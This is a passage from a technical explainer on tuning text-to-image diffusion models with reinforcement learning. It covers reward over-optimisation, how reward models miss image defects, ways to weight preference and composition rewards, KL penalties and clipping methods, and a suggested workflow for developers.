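Images that earn a high reward can still have obvious faults. Hong and colleagues' models trained on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and strong colours, but the images eventually became unrealistically saturated. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM led to simple scenes built around the named objects. Under every reward, including the combination, some images had duplicated limbs or objects, bent tennis rackets, or fused subjects, such as a bear's head on a human body.

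When Wang and colleagues used PickScore as the reward, the symptoms were different. Faces were nearly identical across random seeds and bodies had distorted proportions, even though the run's GenEval score rose by 4 points and its preference scores all improved. They describe the over-optimisation as relatively minor by the numbers, but call the results impractical for real use.

GenEval would register only some of these faults.

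| Symptom | Where it appeared | Likely effect on GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated colours | HPS | Uncertain; could change the colour classifier's errors |
| Simple scenes with few objects | Grounding DINO and ORM | None, or a higher score because objects are easier to detect |
| Duplicated objects | All four of Hong and colleagues' reward settings | A lower score on counting prompts only |
| Fused objects | All four of Hong and colleagues' reward settings | A lower score if the detector no longer recognises one of them |
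| Near-identical faces and distorted bodies | PickScore without a KL penalty | Little or none |
| Lettering that fills the picture | Text rendering without a KL penalty | A lower score, because other objects disappear |

A stable GenEval score doesn't show that a model has avoided over-optimisation, because an image can look badly over-optimised and still match a prompt such as "three red cups to the left of a blue book".

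Reward models miss many of the same faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and a visibly defective one for the same prompt. They checked which image each reward model scored higher, counting ties as half.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 |
| HPS | 0.53 |
| ORM | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
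| ArtifactReward | 0.80 |

HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the defective image higher in 94, which is close to chance. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it scored the clean image 0.227 and the defective one 0.290. The aesthetic score was higher for the defective image in more than half of the pairs. Training a generator on either score therefore does little to discourage such defects.

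Grounding DINO's scores tied on 143 of the 202 pairs, so the defective image usually contained the requested objects about as clearly as the clean one. Visible defects and compositional errors are largely separate problems, so fixing one may not fix the other.

ArtifactReward, the extra reward that Hong and colleagues propose, targets the defects. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

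score = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to improve the question put to the vision-language model, without retraining the model. A program collected the images that the model misjudged with the current question, had a language model analyse the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best predicted the labels. The final version includes instructions to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate style. If some of the labelled images were also in the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is somewhat inflated.

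Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the realism score on WISE from 0.452 to 0.576 for the 1B model and from 0.475 to 0.661 for the 7B model, while the aesthetic rating fell at both sizes, probably because the colours were less intense. The images matched the prompt about as well as before. For the 7B model, the correspondence score on LMM4LMM rose from 0.521 to 0.528, still below the untuned model's 0.542.

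## How to tune for preference without losing composition

Tuning on PickScore alone does little to reward a generator for drawing the right number of cups, so the most direct remedy is to add a reward for composition. Developers can also limit how much tuning changes the generator, or focus the training signal on the part of the image that was wrong.

### Rewarding preference and composition together

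Zheng and colleagues tuned SD3.5-Medium on five rewards: GenEval's own checks, the accuracy of written text, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1. Their method, DiffusionNFT, doesn't need the probability of each denoising step, as Flow-GRPO does. It compares each image's reward with the average for its prompt and turns the result into a number r between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). It then adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary training, and minimises

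r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v is the true direction from the image to the noise, and

v⁺ = v_old + β · (v_new − v_old)

v⁻ = v_old − β · (v_new − v_old)

Here v_old is the prediction of the network that made the images, and v_new is the prediction of the network being trained. Training moves the new network towards reproducing good images and away from reproducing bad ones. When Zheng and colleagues dropped the term for bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once.

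GenEval's checks can't score a prompt such as "a melancholy harbour in fog", so the rewards needed different prompts. Training began with 800 iterations on Pick-a-Pic prompts, using two preference rewards (PickScore and HPSv2.1) and CLIPScore. It then used GenEval-style prompts for 300 iterations, Pick-a-Pic prompts for 200 and GenEval-style prompts for another 200, and ended with 100 iterations on text rendering. These three rewards were used throughout, so the generator never trained on composition alone.

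The table compares this run with two single-reward runs of the same method. All three started from the model without guidance, and their scores also come from sampling without guidance.

| SD3.5-Medium | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no guidance | 0.24 | 20.51 | 0.204 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Untuned, with guidance | 0.63 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
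| Tuned on GenEval only | 0.98 | 21.92 | 0.251 | 5.33 | 0.68 |
| Tuned on PickScore only | 0.53 | 24.03 | 0.315 | 6.17 | 1.29 |
| Tuned on five rewards | 0.94 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

Compared with the guided base model, training on either reward alone raised that reward's score and lowered the other. The joint run kept almost nine-tenths of both gains. It scored 4 points lower on GenEval and 0.23 lower on PickScore than the model specialised for each. The runs also differed in length and sampling steps, so the extra rewards may not account for the whole difference.

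The PickScore-only run more than doubled the GenEval score of the unguided model but ended 10 points below the guided one. Sampling the tuned model with guidance might recover some of that loss.

A model can therefore score high on both preference and GenEval. But GenEval was one of the rewards, so 0.94 is not an independent measure of compositional accuracy. The two held-out metrics, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, both rose, but they measure preference. A separate compositional benchmark or a human count would be needed to confirm the compositional accuracy.

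### A larger compromise on harder prompts

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Flow-DPPO* using GenEval 2, whose prompts combine up to ten elements. They generated 20,000 training prompts from the benchmark's templates and tested on the 800 official ones. One set of runs used only the GenEval 2 score as a reward, and another added CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2. The table shows the results for their method with CPS, a sampler that adds less surplus noise than Flow-GRPO's. The preference scores are for images generated from the GenEval 2 prompts.

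| Base model | Rewards | GenEval 2 | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium | None | 12.4 | 21.00 | 0.213 |
| SD3.5-Medium | GenEval 2 only | 84.1 | 21.99 | 0.262 |
| SD3.5-Medium | All four | 51.6 | 25.72 | 0.415 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | None | 25.4 | 20.92 | 0.228 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | GenEval 2 only | 92.6 | 21.97 | 0.279 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | All four | 55.2 | 26.15 | 0.427 |

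When trained with all four rewards, both generators scored much higher on composition and preference than their base models. But they scored 32 and 37 points lower on GenEval 2 than the generators trained on composition alone, while the gap in Zheng and colleagues' run was only 4 points.

The gains over the base models probably look larger than they would in ordinary use, because the FLUX.2 runs used no guidance and SD3.5-Medium's low starting score suggests that its runs didn't either. GenEval 2 was also both the training reward and the test. A score above 80 is almost double the 44.6 of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one of the strongest generators in Kamath and colleagues' study, so some of the gain may come from fitting images to the judge's scoring.

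### What equal weights mean

Both groups weighted their rewards equally, but they combined them differently, which may explain part of the difference in cost.

Suppose a prompt asks for three cups, and a group contains a plain image of three and a striking image of four. The plain image gets 1 for counting and a PickScore of 22.0. The striking one gets 0.67 for counting, since it is off by one cup in three, and a PickScore of 23.5. Zheng and colleagues divide PickScore by 26 to bring it to a similar scale, so the totals are 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 for the plain image and 0.67 + 0.90 = 1.57 for the striking one. Training therefore favours the image with the correct count.

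Ping and colleagues use GDPO, which standardises each reward within the group before adding them up. For each reward, the higher-scoring image in a group of two gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference. The counting reward and PickScore now cancel out. If HPSv2 also scores the striking image higher, training favours that image, which has four cups.

"Equal weights" can therefore give composition most of the influence or only a quarter of it. A developer who standardises the rewards separately and uses several preference models should probably give composition a larger weight, because PickScore and HPSv2 will often score the same images highly. Neither group reports a run that changes only this weight, so the best value is unknown.

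Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, offer another way to see how rewards combine. For each prompt, their method computes the covariance between the rewards and the images in the group:

average of (R_i − mean R) · (x_i − mean x)

The covariance between the reward and the whole image, which extends the earlier covariance argument, is the direction in which the average image starts to move when high-reward images become more likely. If the best-scoring images tend to have a fourth cup, that direction includes a fourth cup. The covariance for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their separate covariances, so adding a composition reward can cancel the push towards the extra cup without removing the push towards better lighting.

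Wan and colleagues trained SD3.5-Medium for 500 steps with GenEval, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 as rewards and no KL penalty. The total reward rose about as efficiently as with DiffusionNFT, and their method didn't need DiffusionNFT's stabilising schedule. They report this comparison as training curves, so it is better evidence about speed than about composition on an independent test. Their GenEval score of 0.97 on FLUX.1-dev comes from a run with GenEval as the only reward, so it isn't evidence that the method balances composition with preference.

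Adding a composition reward doesn't fix every problem. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator with rewards from HPS and an object detector, its images came out saturated. A developer may also need a reward that penalizes visible defects, such as their ArtifactReward.

### What GenEval can prove after training on it

Liu and colleagues used GenEval's checks as the only reward in one of their Flow-GRPO runs. For counting, the reward is

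r = 1 − |N_generated − N_requested| / N_requested

Partial credit helps training, even though the benchmark gives none for a near miss. Suppose four images generated for "three cups" show two, four, four and five cups. A pass-or-fail reward would give every image 0, so the group would provide no signal. The formula gives 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, so training moves the model away from producing five cups. For prompts about colour or position, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position.

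The training prompts came from GenEval's own scripts, with more prompts for the tasks that the base model did poorly on. Prompts on position, counting and attribute binding were in a ratio of 7:5:3, and there were none on single objects. Liu and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training set, including versions with the objects in reverse order.

The test prompts were new, so the rise from 0.63 to 0.95 can't come from memorising them. The generator can handle new prompts from the same templates, according to the same detector and colour classifier. The score doesn't measure how often a person would agree with them, and Bhatnagar's audit suggests that training on these checks can make the detector more likely to pass images from the tuned model that a person would reject.

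Liu and colleagues ran three further tests that change more than the prompts. In the first, they trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others. In the second, they trained on counts from two to four and tested on five and six. The third was T2I-CompBench++, which has different kinds of objects and relations and uses different judges.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
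| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval tasks with 20 unseen kinds of object, overall | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| The same, counting | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| The same, position | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Counting five or six objects | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| T2I-CompBench++, counting | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| T2I-CompBench++, position in the picture | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| T2I-CompBench++, position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

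The results for unseen objects and larger counts show that what the generator learned extends beyond the training prompts. But training and evaluation probably used the same detector, so some of the gain could come from images whose objects are easier to detect.

T2I-CompBench++ is stronger evidence because it counts objects with UniDet instead of Mask2Former. With the usual ten images per prompt, chance could explain a change of at most about 0.025 in a category. The gains in counting and position are well above that, and the small drop in texture is below it. Counting improved much less than on GenEval. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because T2I-CompBench++ gives credit for objects that are present even when the count is wrong, but a developer still shouldn't expect the whole GenEval rise from 0.50 to 0.95 to carry over to other prompts.

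### Keeping the generator close to its base

Training only on composition can damage image quality, but a KL penalty prevents most of the damage. The table gives more complete scores from Liu and colleagues' two runs. They measured every score except GenEval on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts.

| SD3.5-Medium | GenEval | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
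| Untuned | 0.63 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Trained on GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Trained on GenEval, with KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |

With the penalty, the ImageReward score even rose above the base model's. When PickScore was the reward, the penalty lowered PickScore on the test prompts by only 0.10, from 23.41 to 23.31, and prevented different seeds from producing nearly identical images.

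Training with the penalty takes longer, because it needs more steps and each step also needs a prediction from the base model. The penalty also doesn't guarantee good composition under a preference reward. The released PickScore checkpoint was probably trained with one, and it still fell to 0.54 on GenEval.

Ping and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty while training FLUX.2 on all four rewards. Compared with no penalty, a weight of 0.001 slowed the early rise in PickScore and HPSv2 but led to a higher final GenEval 2 score, without lowering the final score on any other reward. A moderate penalty may therefore keep the easier preference rewards from dominating early training. But each setting was run only once, and GenEval 2 was one of the rewards, so the result doesn't establish that a penalty protects composition when the model is trained only on preference rewards.

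**Early stopping** only requires scoring saved checkpoints, but it can't find a better model than those the run passed through. In Liu and colleagues' two runs, the unpenalised model had lost far more quality than the penalised one at the same GenEval score. This shows that real training doesn't follow the ideal solution described earlier, under which stopping early and adding a penalty would both mean a smaller λ and produce the same images at the same reward.

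**GARDO**, the method of He, Ye and colleagues, applies the penalty only to images whose reward seems unreliable, and periodically replaces the frozen reference model with a more recent version of the tuned one. These changes leave the generator freer to improve. But once the reference model has been replaced, the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the base model, so a developer still has to check composition separately.

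GRPO-Guard, Wang and colleagues' method, repairs the clipping in Flow-GRPO by normalising the probability ratios to centre on 1, so that the upper limit takes effect again. It also evens out update sizes across denoising steps. After training on PickScore, the GenEval score was 0.70 with GRPO-Guard and 0.67 with plain Flow-GRPO. This 3-point lead is only slightly larger than chance could produce with four images per prompt, and it comes from one run of each method.

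GRPO-Guard's better clipping does not remove the need for a held-out check, since Ping and colleagues got mixed results with it. When they trained SD3.5-Medium on all four rewards, GRPO-Guard reached 47.8 on GenEval 2, against 39.9 for Flow-GRPO. But when they used GRPO-Guard to train FLUX.2 on GenEval 2 alone, the model's PickScore on ordinary prompts fell from 20.05 to 18.45, while plain Flow-GRPO scored 20.84.

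**Flow-DPPO** replaces the clipping. Ping and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how much the network has changed, because it depends on the random noise in each step. The standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm is √(2 · KL), where KL is the divergence between the old and new networks' distributions for that step. If the divergence is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.2, and ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 are common even when the network has changed by the same amount at every step, so whether clipping stops an update depends partly on the noise.

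For a flow model, the program can calculate the divergence exactly from predictions that it already has:

KL = ‖μ_old − μ_new‖² / (2σ²)

where μ is the centre of the distribution for the next half-finished image and σ is its spread. Flow-DPPO blocks an update only if the divergence is above a set limit and the update would move the network even further away. Updates that bring the network back always go through.

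The next table compares the three methods on SD3.5-Medium with all four rewards and Flow-GRPO's usual sampler. The last column is the divergence from the base model, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | GenEval 2 | PickScore, ordinary prompts | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 22.07 | 3.81 |
| GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 22.32 | 3.33 |
| Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 22.58 | 2.49 |

With one image per prompt, chance could explain a difference of up to about 4.9 points on GenEval 2. Flow-DPPO and GRPO-Guard are therefore level on composition, and both are clearly ahead of Flow-GRPO in this comparison. Flow-DPPO also stayed closest to the base model. However, it limits how far the model moves in each round of updates, not over the whole run, so many small changes could still add up. In one of the FLUX.2 settings, Flow-DPPO with the CPS sampler ended up further from the base model than CPS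 with ordinary clipping. The main experiments took about 90,000 GPU hours, which helps explain why developers rarely repeat such runs to measure how much the results vary.

### Putting the signal where the error is

Diffusion-DPO weights every part of the image equally, so a small error, such as an extra cup, has little effect on the loss. Region-aware tuning puts more weight on the parts that determine whether the image matches the prompt. If the loss covered only the region with the extra cup, for example, a difference in the wallpaper would have no effect on it.

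BiDPO, which Liu, Peng and colleagues used to raise T2I-CompBench scores, combines region-aware training with pairs that differ in composition. It suits attribute binding and counting especially well, because the images in an ordinary pair often differ in so many ways that the label barely identifies the error. However, a person or program has to build the pairs and find the regions, and any mistakes carry over into training. Pairs made for composition also contain little information about beauty, so a developer who wants both would still need ordinary preference pairs. ToPO finds its regions automatically from the words of the prompt, but its weighting seems to help with colours and textures rather than counts.

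Reinforcement learning can instead direct the signal to particular denoising steps, such as the early ones that settle the layout. In all the GRPO-style methods they compared, Ping and colleagues added random noise at only three steps per image, chosen at random from the first half of the process. They did this to make training faster and better, but it should also help composition, because the rewards then depend on changes made while the layout is still forming. However, choosing the steps this way doesn't identify which object was wrong.

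### A working order

For a developer who wants more attractive images and can't afford to lose compositional accuracy, these results suggest the following order of work.

1. **Choose the rewards and their weights.** Combine a preference reward with a check on objects, counts, colours and positions, and include prompts that ask for these things. Before training, score a few groups of images and see whether an attractive image with a wrong count beats a plain correct one. If it does, give composition more weight.
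2. **Hold one compositional benchmark out.** If GenEval's checks are a reward, use T2I-CompBench++ for counting and position, or GenEval 2 with a judge that played no part in training. Score the base model first, with the guidance and prompt handling that it would have in use.
3. **Start with a moderate KL penalty.** If the held-out score falls, compare a stronger penalty at the same level of reward. If the loss remains, change the rewards.
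4. **Save and score a checkpoint every few hundred steps.** Track the held-out categories separately, along with each reward and the variety of images across seeds.
5. **Stop at the turn.** When the held-out score falls by more than chance while the rewards still rise, go back to the best checkpoint and confirm its lead with fresh images.
6. **Audit by eye.** Run the blind human check described earlier on images from the base model and the chosen checkpoint.
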